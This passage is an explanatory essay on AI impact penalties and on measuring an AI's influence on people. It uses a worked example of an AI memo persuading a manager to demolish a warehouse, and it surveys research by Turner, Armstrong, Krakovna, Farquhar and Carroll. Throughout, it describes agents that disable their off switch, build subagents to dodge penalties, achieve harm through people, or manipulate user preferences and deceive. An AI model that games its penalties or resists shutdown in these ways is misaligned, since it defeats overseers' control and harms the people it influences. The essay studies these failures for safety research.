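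One remedy would be to count the subagent's options together with the agent's. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a subagent well enough for this. A boulder that the agent has set rolling could take the second robot's place, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. The same is nearly true of a robot that always follows a fixed program. It does make sense to ask what would happen if Dana decided differently, since she could have refused to sign. But if the measure counted her abilities as the AI's, the AI would be penalized whenever she became more capable, and would again have a reason to hold her back.

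A commenter on Armstrong's post saw a similar danger in dropping the comparison with idling. The agent would then have an incentive to keep people from getting good at the auxiliary goals, because the penalty doesn't distinguish people from subagents. The commenter compared this to deciding who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, where the answer depends partly on Carl's age. Turner called responsibility a red herring in impact measurement. That is easier to accept if the only aim is to limit the AI's power, but the demolition memo can do its damage without giving the AI any power.

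### What an agent-neutral measure costs

An agent-neutral measure that covers the warehouse counts the demolition no matter who carries it out, under the initial inaction baseline or in a rollout. But the designer has to choose which facts go on the list. Attainable utility was attractive partly because its auxiliary goals could be random, and an agent-neutral measure loses that advantage. Such a measure also detects only changes to the facts on the list. Armstrong noted that twenty billion questions wouldn't stop an agent from building a subagent inside its own box. Similarly, unless the list included who holds authority over buildings, Dana could acquire authority over every warehouse in the company and the AI would incur no penalty until she used it.

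### Intent verification

Turner's 2018 safeguard leaves the measure unchanged but tests each step and rules out any that serves the agent's own task no better than doing nothing. This should stop an agent from using a step on a device whose only function is to keep the penalty low.

Armstrong asked how the test could distinguish such a plan from an honest attempt to have little impact, since an honest attempt also includes steps that don't help the task. In one example, an agent orders one paperclip from a machine that makes them on request, and the machine asks whether the agent is sure it doesn't want more. Answering yes doesn't help make paperclips, but it is the restrained behavior that designers want. Turner replied that many gentle plans should still pass, since making one paperclip is better than making none, but left open how far this holds.

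The test can also make an agent wait. If nothing in the environment is random and the agent can carry out its plan at any time, acting now is no better than acting later, so every action fails the test until the last possible moment. Turner accepted this for such environments but expected them to be rare.

Intent verification has a larger gap for influence on people, because it blocks steps that only serve to evade the penalty, and most harmful persuasion has another purpose. Suppose the AI's task is to cut the company's property costs. A memo persuading Dana to demolish the warehouse serves that task directly, so it passes the test.

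### Turner's 2020 revisions

In 2020 Turner tried to remove the loophole by changing the auxiliary goal to the agent's own task. He chose the task because an agent gains power in order to do better at it, and the agent can't get much better at the task while its measured ability to do it stays constant.

Further changes followed. The penalty now ignored immediate reward, since the agent should be free to do its job, and applied only to increases in ability. Turner also rescaled it, because a one-step comparison can be tiny even when the stakes are high, as in the off-switch case. The result was

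$$\beta \cdot \frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_{t+1}) \mid a_t] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_{t+1}) \mid \varnothing],\ 0\big)}{V_R(s_t) - Q_R(s_t, \varnothing)}.$$

$R$ is now the agent's own task reward, $V_R$ is the most of it the agent could collect from a state, and $Q_R(s_t, \varnothing)$ is the most it could collect if it idled for the current step. The denominator is therefore the reward the agent loses by idling once. If that loss is zero, the agent idles.

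In the shutdown test, the original penalty without a forecast failed to stop the agent from disabling its off switch at any weight up to 1. The revised penalty prevented this at weights above 0.125. Krakovna considered results from one gridworld far from sufficient evidence.

The revision also didn't answer Armstrong's argument. An idling agent still incurs no penalty, and Armstrong showed that the agent could time the creation of a subagent so that pausing for a step made no difference to its prospects. Each step of the work then looks the same as idling. Turner concluded that the weakness now lay in how the penalty measures inaction, rather than in the choice of auxiliary goals.

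Krakovna mainly objected that the revised penalty no longer measured side effects. Suppose an AI designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The AI would be penalized for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic, because the pandemic doesn't make it any better at designing viruses. Similarly, if the AI's task is to write memos, Dana's demolition of the warehouse brings no penalty because it doesn't help the AI write more of them. Turner agreed that the revised penalty was unsuitable for ordinary side effects and defended it only for systems of superhuman ability, where taking power seemed the greater danger. Even for those systems, Turner gave a 65% probability that penalizing gains in the agent's own ability was better than penalizing gains in other abilities.

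Shah doubted that the underlying idea, doing a task without becoming more able to do it, was clear. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips but not to increase production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair machines, make the staff work longer hours, or spread propaganda that led other people to hand over paperclips. Turner thought these were good questions but didn't settle them. The propaganda resembles Dana's memo, since it gets results through other people without adding machines.

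A later design by Nayebi relies less on the impact penalty. It makes attainable utility one of five separate objectives in strict order of priority, along with deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and the task itself. The truthfulness objective would rule out a memo with invented repair costs, but not an accurate memo that left Dana 90% likely to sign.

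## The view that influence on people should be measured directly

The measures discussed so far treat Dana like any other part of the environment, such as a conveyor belt. Other proposals use causal diagrams to separate the effects an AI has through people from its other effects, so that a designer can handle the two differently.

### The routes from memo to demolition

In the warehouse example, the diagram is a single chain:

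$$\text{memo} \to \text{Dana's belief} \to \text{signature} \to \text{demolition}$$

Let $Y(m, b)$ be the expected damage if the AI does $m$ and Dana believes what she would have believed had it done $b$. Each letter is 1 for sending the memo and 0 for idling. If they differ, $Y$ describes a world that can't occur, such as one where Dana reacts to a memo that nobody sent. Three quantities follow:

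- The total effect is $Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = 90 - 5 = 85$.
- The direct effect, with Dana's belief held where it would have been without the memo, is $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0) = 5 - 5 = 0$.
- The effect through Dana, with only her belief changed, is $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0) = 90 - 5 = 85$.

The separation is less clear when the AI can also cause damage by a second route. Suppose it also switches off the warehouse's heating when it sends the memo, and the pipes burst. The burst pipes do damage of 10 if the building stays up and add nothing if it comes down.

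| What the AI does | Dana believes what she would after | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Idles | No memo | 5 |
| Sends the memo, heating off | No memo | 14.5 |
| Idles | The memo | 90 |
| Sends the memo, heating off | The memo | 91 |

The total effect is now 86, but the direct effect of 9.5 and the effect of 85 through Dana add up to 94.5. The sum is too high because the burst pipes matter less once the building is likely to come down. With Dana already persuaded, the heating accounts for only $91 - 90 = 1$, and $85 + 1$ gives the right total. A designer who wants to penalize the two routes separately therefore has to decide which one to measure first.

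### Taking away the reward for changing someone's mind

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to write down which beliefs users ought to have, but an AI with a reason to change those beliefs could do a lot of damage. The paper proposes designing the AI so that it has no such reason.

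An agent can have an incentive to control something only if the diagram contains a path from its action, through that thing, to its reward. A path-specific objective cuts the path in the calculation that the agent learns from, though not in the world. Let $Z_a$ be what the delicate state becomes after action $a$, and let $\bar a$ be a default action. An ordinary agent maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)]$, where $U$ is its total reward. The path-specific agent maximizes

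$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big],$$

so it scores every action as if the delicate state had developed as it would under the default.

Suppose the AI's task is to cut property costs, and it earns 60 points if the warehouse is gone. An ordinary agent expects $0.90 \times 60 = 54$ points with the memo and $0.05 \times 60 = 3$ without it. If Dana's belief is the delicate state, the path-specific agent assumes a 5% chance of a signature in both cases, so it expects 3 points whatever it writes and gains nothing by being persuasive.

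This method changes the task reward, whereas an impact penalty leaves the reward alone and adds a charge. Turner's 2018 scheme left people's decisions out of the penalty but kept them in the reward, and this is why scapegoating paid. The four possible combinations give an AI different reasons to influence Dana:

| Reward depends on Dana's reaction | Penalty depends on Dana's reaction | What the AI gains from |
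|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Persuading or restraining her, whichever is worth more |
| Yes | No | Persuading her |
| No | Yes | Making her less likely to sign, if necessary by restraining her |
| No | No | Neither |

The approach in the last row avoids both clinginess and scapegoating, which no choice of baseline did. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in two simulated settings. In the first, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path along a river. The long path earns 1 point and the short one 10, but the agent can take the short path only by barging the person into the river. An ordinary agent did this and earned 10 points, or −1 on a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging. The path-specific agent, which treated the person's position as the delicate state, took the long path.

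In a variant, the agent acted at random 10% of the time and sometimes accidentally knocked the person into the river. It then took the short path, which was now open. The method calculates the default from the person's present state, so the default resets at every step, as it does with the stepwise inaction baseline. The reset is less dangerous here because the agent had nothing to gain by barging at the earlier step. But if the AI has accidentally convinced Dana that old warehouses are worthless, the method lets it base its next plan on that belief.

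### When an indifferent agent still changes minds

The second test used a simulated recommender system, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who got good recommendations visited more often, and all users grew more interested in the topics they saw. Twenty neural networks learned to predict clicks, and the training periodically replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection favored networks that made their users more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since a service may reasonably earn loyalty by being good.

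Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations moved preferences somewhat, and accurate ones moved them further because they showed people more of the same topic. The objective removed the networks' incentive to change users' preferences, but their recommendations still changed them as a side effect.

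Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They know of no general way to prove that a state is stable.

Dana's belief is probably not stable in this sense. Suppose the AI also earns 1 point for a well-written memo, and the best-written version leaves Dana 90% likely to sign. The path-specific agent expects 4 points from this version and 3 from a dull one, so it sends the better memo and the warehouse is probably demolished. An impact penalty with a good forecast would have subtracted 85 points. The path-specific objective stops the AI from searching for whatever persuades Dana, but it doesn't deter the AI from sending a memo that persuades her by accident, as the forecast-based penalty does.

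The method also depends on estimating what would happen in a world that never occurs. Beyond a single step, even unlimited experiments can't determine the effect along one causal path without further assumptions. Designers can calculate this effect in a simulator, but the simulator would have to model Dana.

The largest drawback of measuring influence directly is the loss of useful influence. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a player who is strong 90% of the time signals to an opponent who wants to attack only weak players. Ordinary training produced an agent that bluffed by always defending its position, whereas the agent trained with a path-specific objective honestly retreated when it was weak.

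In the other game, an informant knows a number and a second player guesses it from the informant's report. The informant earns a reward when the guess is right, but in one round out of ten it can earn more from a particular wrong guess. The path-specific informant learned nothing, because its reports could earn a reward only by influencing the other player. Similarly, an AI adviser has no reason to tell Dana that the roof is unsafe if its advice can't earn it a reward by influencing her beliefs.

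Sahbane and colleagues did better with a shield, a check that rejects any policy that would deceive. A policy counts as deceptive if the agent intends to cause the other player's decision, the other player ends up with a false belief, and the agent doesn't share that belief. Under the shield, the informant learned to report truthfully in every round. But the check ran through every possible situation, which was feasible only because the games were tiny. It also detects only lies, so it would allow an accurate memo that leads Dana to demolish the warehouse.

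### How much of an effect travels through other people

A designer who doesn't want to cut the causal path through people can still measure the effect that passes along it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from intensive care. An AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician may override it. If a different recommendation would have saved the patient, the reason may be that the recommended treatment was better, or only that the recommendation would have prompted the clinician to override it.

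Their definition of an agent-specific effect uses three worlds. Adapted to Dana, they are:

1. The AI sends the memo.
2. The AI idles.
3. The AI idles, but Dana does what she would have done in the first world.

The effect through Dana is the damage in the third world minus the damage in the second, $90 - 5 = 85$. Turner tried the third world as the default in 2018 to keep this effect out of the penalty, but the same construction can measure it.

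The measure also has the problem that made Turner abandon that default. If the person can smash a vase only because the machine pushed it within reach, the vase survives in the third world and the measured effect through the person is zero. The same would happen if Dana could sign only because the AI had drawn up the contract. The measure works best when an AI changes what people want to do, because it misses effects that depend on the AI changing what they can do.

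Tracking only the AI's messages would miss its influence on people who react to events, though it would be simpler. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a clinician who ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. An early treatment can change the patient's condition and so change what the clinician does later. Agent-specific effects include this influence, while an ordinary path-specific effect can miss it. Similarly, Dana could decide to demolish a warehouse because the AI had let it decay.

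As with path-specific effects, no experiment can determine these quantities without an added assumption. Suppose 90 of 100 managers sign after reading the memo and five would have signed without it. If those five are among the 90, the memo made the difference for $85/90$, or about 94%, of those who signed. If the five are instead contrarians who sign only when nobody urges them to, the memo made the difference for all 90. A trial that sent the memo to half of a large group of managers would produce the same percentages in both cases. The paper assumes that hidden chance factors push behavior in a consistent direction, which rules out the contrarians.

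The researchers tested the measure in two simulations. In the first, six agents moved through a network, and the researchers knew the correct answers. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the model of the agents' behavior was slightly wrong, but could be far off when the assumption about chance was wrong. In the second, the sepsis case, the researchers examined treatments that would very likely have saved patients who died or otherwise failed to recover, and varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative treatments had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone, on a scale where 1 is certain success.

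A follow-up paper divides up the whole effect. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through agents} - \text{reverse effect through states}.$$

The last term is the change that would result if everyone kept their new behavior but the action no longer affected the world directly. The burst pipes case needed this correction. Dana's part is 85 and undoing the heating gives $90 - 91 = -1$, so the result is $85 - (-1) = 86$.

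In one simulated case, overriding the AI at the tenth step would have given the clinician an 82% chance of saving the patient. About 46% of that effect went through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and the rest through the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such figures to assign blame, so that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's later responses would bear 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it.

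The measured influence depends heavily on what counts as an action. In the sepsis simulation, the clinician's share of the effect fell to zero when the clinician trusted the AI completely, because a clinician who never overrides the AI never acts. If demolitions at Dana's company went ahead unless she objected, and she never objected, the measured influence through her would be zero, but it would be 85 if the demolitions needed her signature.

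The other result comes from a gridworld in which a language model gave instructions to two agents that delivered objects. The researchers made one agent pick up the wrong object, and the language model issued a new instruction in response. The language model's share of the effect was still zero, since it could change the world only by instructing others. Similarly, if the memo persuaded Dana's adviser and the adviser persuaded Dana, the whole effect would be attributed to Dana.

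### Splitting the damage between Dana and the AI

Turner thought in 2018 that the Shapley value might point to a better scheme. A player's Shapley value is the average of what that player adds on joining, taken over every order in which the players could join. In this example, a player who hasn't joined does nothing, so the building stands unless Dana joins.

| Order | Dana adds | The AI adds |
|---|---|---|
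| Dana, then the AI | 5 | 85 |
| The AI, then Dana | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 47.5 | 42.5 |

The AI's Shapley penalty of 42.5 is halfway between the 85 it would receive under the full forecast and the zero it would receive for Dana's decision under Turner's scheme. With only two players, the Shapley rule halves the penalty's weight for anything that passes through Dana. This also halves the AI's incentive to restrain her, since taking away her authority before sending the memo would reduce its penalty by 42.5 instead of 85. But the memo raises the AI's expected task reward by 51 points, so at a weight of 1, the full penalty deters the AI from sending it and the Shapley penalty doesn't.

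The split also depends on how many people take part. Suppose, for simplicity, that nobody would sign without the memo. The AI and Dana then split the expected damage of 90, at 45 each. If the company requires three signatures, and the same memo makes it 90% likely that all three people sign, the AI and the three signers get 22.5 each, which halves the AI's charge even though the expected damage is still 90.

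The Shapley value does better when either of two AIs could have persuaded Dana alone. A comparison that removes one AI at a time assigns zero to both, because the other would still have persuaded her. The Shapley value assigns about 14 to each, because each is the first to persuade her in one of the six possible orders.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how researchers have used the rule to divide blame. The shares are consistent and always add up to the total. But they are calculated from who was needed, so they would be the same if the AI had threatened Dana instead of advising her.

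### Replaying language-model agents

Nobody can rerun Dana's week, but a researcher can restart a language-model agent from the same point as often as they like. *Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, 2026) uses this to find which step made an agent fail, for example by issuing a refund it shouldn't have. The software generates one step again with the same model, lets the run continue, and repeats this many times to measure how often the outcome changes. It can also force a particular action or edit what the agent has read.

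When a failure needs two bad steps together, the software uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility between them. Testing each step alone while leaving the other bad makes each look fully responsible, so their shares add up to about 200%. In an artificial case with a known answer, the Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about zero for a third. The estimates added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

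Redrawing a step would not work well for the memo, because an AI that always writes the same persuasive memo would write it again and the software would measure no effect from that step. The researcher would have to force the AI to do something else, which requires a default.

Two other methods vary the messages between agents. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes one called C3, which keeps the history before a decision fixed, replaces one agent's message with alternatives, and measures whether the team still reaches its goal. In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), an agent about to act receives another agent's real message, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format.

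A placebo would also help in measuring influence on people. Comparing the memo with silence would mix Dana's response to its arguments with her reaction to the assistant going quiet. Using a dull memo of the same length as the comparison would avoid this problem. The tasks in *SwarmSafe-Delta* are synthetic and allow the agent only one action, so they isolate a message's effect but don't show how often such effects cause harm in real systems.

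### Comparing people with how they would have developed

The methods above follow an effect through a person to some outcome. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) instead penalize the change in the person. They worry that a recommender trained for long-term engagement will shift its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

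As a reference they use "natural" preferences, which are those the users would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. This gets around the lack of a well-defined no-op, because a feed has to show something. The recommender then earns a reward according to how much users would value what they chose, judged by three sets of preferences:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big]$$

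$u_t$ is the preferences users have now, $u_0$ the preferences they started with, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ their natural preferences. $\hat r$ is the value of the chosen item under each, and the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ were both 1 in the experiments. Suppose Dana values the demolition at 10 because of the memo. She would have valued it at −6 before the memo, and at −8 after reading a random selection of property reports. The AI's score for the demolition is $10 - 6 - 8 = -4$, even though Dana is now very happy with it.

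The experiments used simulated users, so that the researchers could check the true preferences. These are the average scores of three recommenders that learned from the simulated users directly:

| Recommender | Present preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
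| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender shifted users' preferences into one small region, where their choices had zero or negative value by their original standards. The penalized recommender has the highest total score, partly because it was trained to maximize that total. It also scores high under the other two sets of preferences, but achieving this reduced present engagement by about 30%.

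A real company can't observe preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. Recommenders trained against this model ranked in the same order. But the model's estimate for the unpenalized recommender was 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36, while its estimate for the penalized one was nearly correct. The estimate was therefore least accurate for the system that manipulated its users most, which is the one a designer most needs to detect.

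Two years later, a team that again included Carroll, Dragan and Stuart Russell found that natural preferences aren't a safe standard either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a character named Derek most wants to be a poet but isn't pursuing it, and he would hate being one. Left alone, he would keep the ambition, so an AI that serves his natural preferences pushes him into a life he dislikes and changes his preferences in the process.

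The paper compares eight objectives, including this one, and finds that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows the AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. It rules out the memo because the unpersuaded Dana objects to the demolition. It might also rule out an accurate warning about the roof, since a Dana who believes the roof is sound would see no point in moving the staff out.

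### Who decides which influence is acceptable

Turner objected that a rule separating a threat at gunpoint from ordinary influence seems to need a judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Suppose the AI could raise the chance of Dana's signature from 5% to 90% either by giving her accurate figures or by threatening to get her fired. The effect through Dana is 85 percentage points in both cases, and the Shapley split is the same. A path-specific objective removes the reward for both. A preference-shift penalty might even penalize the threat less, since Dana could give in to it without changing her mind about warehouses.

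Carroll and colleagues give a more general reason to think Turner was right. In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob strongly objects at first, but once converted he wants more of the same. An AI that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it has more than two steps. The researchers point out that the same numbers could describe a different story in which the influence seems desirable. A formula that uses only the numbers therefore cannot distinguish the good case from the bad one.

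Each method leaves part of the judgment to the designer:

| Method | What the designer has to decide |
|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Which parts of a person's mind or life are delicate, and what default to assume for them |
| Agent-specific effects | Whose actions count, and what to do with the result |
| Shapley split | Who the players are, and what each does by default |
| Preference-shift penalty | Which reference policy is harmless, and how much weight it gets |
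| Shield against deception | That lying is the kind of influence to forbid |

Only the last of these evaluates how the AI influences someone, and it does so by specifying a particular wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. But a designer can forbid the AI from using Dana's beliefs as a means without making the harder decision of which beliefs she ought to have.

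The objection rules out a formula that sorts influence on its own, but a designer may not need one. A company can forbid its AI to threaten or lie, much as it does with its staff, and use these measures for the remaining influence. Carroll and colleagues note that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to weigh changing preferences. The accurate memo is the difficult case because it breaks no such rule, and whether 85 is too much influence depends on whether Dana was right to sign.

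## Where the views part, and the evidence on each point

The views disagree partly about values and partly about questions that evidence can inform: whether Dana's signature counts as something the AI did, whether anyone can forecast it, and whether AI systems lead people to act in this way at all.

### Whether Dana's signature is an effect of the AI

Penalizing the AI in advance for the demolition and comparing the outcome with a world in which the AI never acted both make sense only if Dana's decision counts as an effect of the memo. Turner's 2018 scheme rests on the assumption that it does not, and the methods that measure influence directly let a designer take either side. The argument about subagents depends least on the answer, because a measure of the AI's own options can miss a lasting change in Dana, whoever is responsible for it.

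Turner illustrated the difficulty with five ways to cause a small forest fire in California. A person can

1. light it openly,
2. deliberately persuade someone else to light it,
3. incite someone without meaning to, though perhaps predictably,
4. start a moderately complex chain of events that convinces someone to light it, or
5. cause it through a butterfly effect, a tiny disturbance that happens to grow.

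Turner thought the five cases, taken literally, may not differ much in responsibility, because in each one the fire happens if the person acts and not otherwise. People may regard some of the cases as beyond their control only because they are unsure how their actions will turn out. Someone who knew exactly what would follow and acted anyway could blame nobody else. But an agent that accepted responsibility for all five would have a reason to take precautions wherever its influence might reach, including against other people.

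This reasoning assumes complete knowledge. A penalty on expected damage treats lighting a fire differently from causing one through a butterfly effect, because it depends on how much an action raises the chance of a fire when it is taken. Lighting the fire makes it nearly certain, while a butterfly effect, like the voter's apricots, hardly changes the chance. The memo raises the chance of demolition by 85 percentage points, which puts it much nearer to lighting the fire. The penalty is the same whether the AI meant the memo to persuade Dana or merely could have predicted that it would, although most people would probably judge those two cases differently.

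### Defaults based on expectations and duties

Rohin Shah suggested a different default: what people expected the agent to do. In his traffic example, the default for other drivers under the stepwise inaction baseline is that they all fall into a coma at the wheel. This would cause many crashes and traffic jams, so drivers who keep driving have an enormous impact on everyone around them. If the default is what people expected, ordinary driving has almost no impact, and a driver who lost consciousness would have a large one.

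Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline has problems, but pointed out that the initial inaction baseline would compare the driver with one who never left the garage. Shah replied that the roads are always empty under that baseline, so people would feel the impact of other drivers whenever they couldn't drive at 120 miles an hour. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, whereas a training episode has a definite start.

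Krakovna's other objection was that expectations are hard to determine. They are subjective, a designer would need a lot of information from people to learn them, and one person's expectations can conflict. Someone may be surprised by a colleague's behavior and also think that they should have expected it. Shah accepted that there was no clear way to implement this default. He had proposed it to predict what people would call impactful, and had no strong opinion on which default would best prevent a catastrophe.

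In the warehouse example, suppose Dana expected a neutral summary that would have left her 15% likely to sign. The persuasive demolition memo then adds 75 to the expected damage. The routine parking note adds nothing because she expected it, although the AI received a penalty of 60 for it when the baseline was silence. But if Dana expects persuasive memos, the demolition memo adds nothing either. An AI could therefore lower its penalties by persuading people so often that they come to expect it.

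Formal accounts of harm require the same choice of default. On the counterfactual account, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so we have to specify what would otherwise have happened. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. If she has no obligation to him, the default is to give him nothing, and she hasn't harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she owes them to him, so the default is to hand them over and keeping them harms him.

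Preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect, is a further difficulty. For example, if Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have, the plain comparison finds no harm, because Bob would have lost them anyway. A path-specific comparison, like the ones used for influence on people, can recover the harm by holding fixed that Eve did nothing and measuring what Alice's theft changed by itself. The same problem arises with Dana if a colleague was about to send her the same memo and dropped the idea when the AI's memo arrived. The plain comparison then gives an impact of 0 for the AI, while the path-specific one gives 85.

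The path-specific comparison isn't always right, though. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, and this prevents Eve from stealing $2. Intuitively, Alice has harmed Bob. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him to give him a painless death. Some philosophers argue that Alice hasn't harmed him. Both stories have the same causal diagram and the same ranking of outcomes, yet the path-specific comparison seems right for the first and the plain one for the second. The diagram is therefore not enough to determine whether an AI that preempted a colleague should be penalized for the demolition. Carroll and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about formulas meant to separate good influence from bad.

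### How people assign responsibility

Researchers can at least find out how people judge such cases. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, reports three experiments from Stanford University. Participants watched animations in which a red player tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue player can move boxes into or out of red's way.

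The first experiment had 200 participants, in four groups of 50, and used 30 animations. On scales from 0 to 100, one group judged what blue intended, another whether red would have succeeded if blue hadn't been there, another how much effort blue made, and the last how responsible blue was for the outcome. The intention and counterfactual judgments together predicted the average responsibility ratings with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.90 with intention alone and 0.68 with the counterfactual alone.

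The second experiment, with 150 participants and 24 animations, is closer to the memo. Red now tries to guess what blue is up to, so blue can hinder red just by misleading it. In one animation, blue walks to a box and picks it up as if to help, then leaves it where it is. Red has to turn back and runs out of time. The best-fitting formula was

$$\text{responsibility} = 5.24 + 0.38\, I + 0.55\, C,$$

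where $I$ is how sure people were that blue intended the outcome, and $C$ is how sure they were that the outcome would have been different without blue. In the first experiment the weights had been 0.69 and 0.25, so the difference blue made now counted for more.

People evidently hold one agent partly responsible for what it leads another to do. Puzzles with boxes differ greatly from office memos, but the formula suggests how much intention might matter. If Dana signs, the chance that she wouldn't have signed without the memo is about 94%, assuming that the memo discourages nobody from signing. With $C$ at 94, the formula gives a responsibility of 95 if people are certain that the AI meant her to sign, and 57 if they are certain that it meant her not to. A penalty on expected damage is the same in both cases.

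The third experiment, with 100 participants, also asked about red. The same pair met twice, and red always failed in the second round. Half the participants saw both rounds and half saw only the second.

| | Red's responsibility | Blue's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw both rounds | 72.7 | 49.9 |
| Participants who saw only the second round | 44.0 | 59.5 |
| Cases where blue tried to help | 75.7 | 29.5 |
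| Cases where blue hindered | 42.0 | 79.7 |

Participants who saw both rounds blamed red more, because it should have learned from the first round. When blue hindered red, the two ratings added up to about 122. People therefore weren't dividing a fixed amount of responsibility, as the Shapley value does. By this standard, Dana can be largely responsible for signing without the AI being correspondingly less responsible.

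The counterfactual in these experiments removes blue from the scene, which resembles the initial inaction baseline. Wu and colleagues note that people could make many other comparisons and that how they choose among them is an open question. A comparison that starts after blue's feint, as the stepwise baseline would, already includes a misled red, so blue's later idling makes no difference under it. The model without blue fits well, which suggests that people look back further than one step, but the experiments didn't test the two comparisons against each other.

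A version with advice instead of boxes, and an AI instead of blue, would show whether these judgments carry over to cases like Dana's. It would still be evidence about blame, which an impact penalty isn't meant to assign. A designer who wants fewer demolished warehouses can count Dana's signature among the AI's effects without deciding who is to blame, provided the penalty doesn't lead the AI to restrain her.

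### How well anyone can forecast the signature

The proposal to penalize the AI when it sends the memo depends on a forecast of Dana's reaction, and a forecast of 20% instead of 90% left most of the damage unpenalized. Penalties on changes in preferences need similar forecasts. The initial inaction baseline needs less forecasting because it uses what Dana actually did.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. In their study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked the language model GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as investing or loneliness. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as selling something, or benign. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read each conversation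 and the first rating, and predicted the second.

Predicted and actual changes correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46. The root-mean-square error was between 20 and 22 points. Predicting the average change for everybody would have given an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes, and the best predictor reduced that error by only about a tenth. Adding people's demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions. Existing methods for detecting manipulation in text did worse, and all but one of their scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved.

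The models in this test could read the whole conversation, including the person's replies. Calculating an impact penalty is harder because it requires forecasting the person's reaction before the AI sends anything. However, all four predictors were older models, and current ones may do better.

In another study, detailed knowledge of a person also did little to improve predictions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation with the real answers was about 0.20. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, these "digital twins" scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic facts and 0.734 for one given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The questions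 were mostly typical of surveys and didn't test how people react to an AI's advice.

Studies of advice give similar results. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio and received an AI's recommendation. How far they ended up from the recommendation depended mainly on how far from it they started. The type of advice and traits such as age, risk tolerance and attitude to AI together explained only 4.5% of the variation in how far people moved. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a persuasion experiment with 1,523 participants. None of five traits that might affect receptiveness, including trust in language models, significantly changed the effect after correction for multiple tests.

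*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger link. How much people said they relied on the AI explained 18% of the variation in how far they agreed with its advice. But both this figure and the 4.5% describe how well a formula fits the people it was fitted to, and forecasts for new people would probably be less accurate.

A designer may not need to predict what Dana in particular will do. The penalties add up to the expected harm as long as the forecast probabilities are right on average, so the designer could rely on what managers usually do. The evidence on average predictions is more encouraging. In the test by Shen and colleagues, the average errors ranged from 1.6 points too low to 2.8 points too high. The twins built by Peng and colleagues missed people's average answer by about a third of a standard deviation, slightly more than the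 error from surveying ten people.

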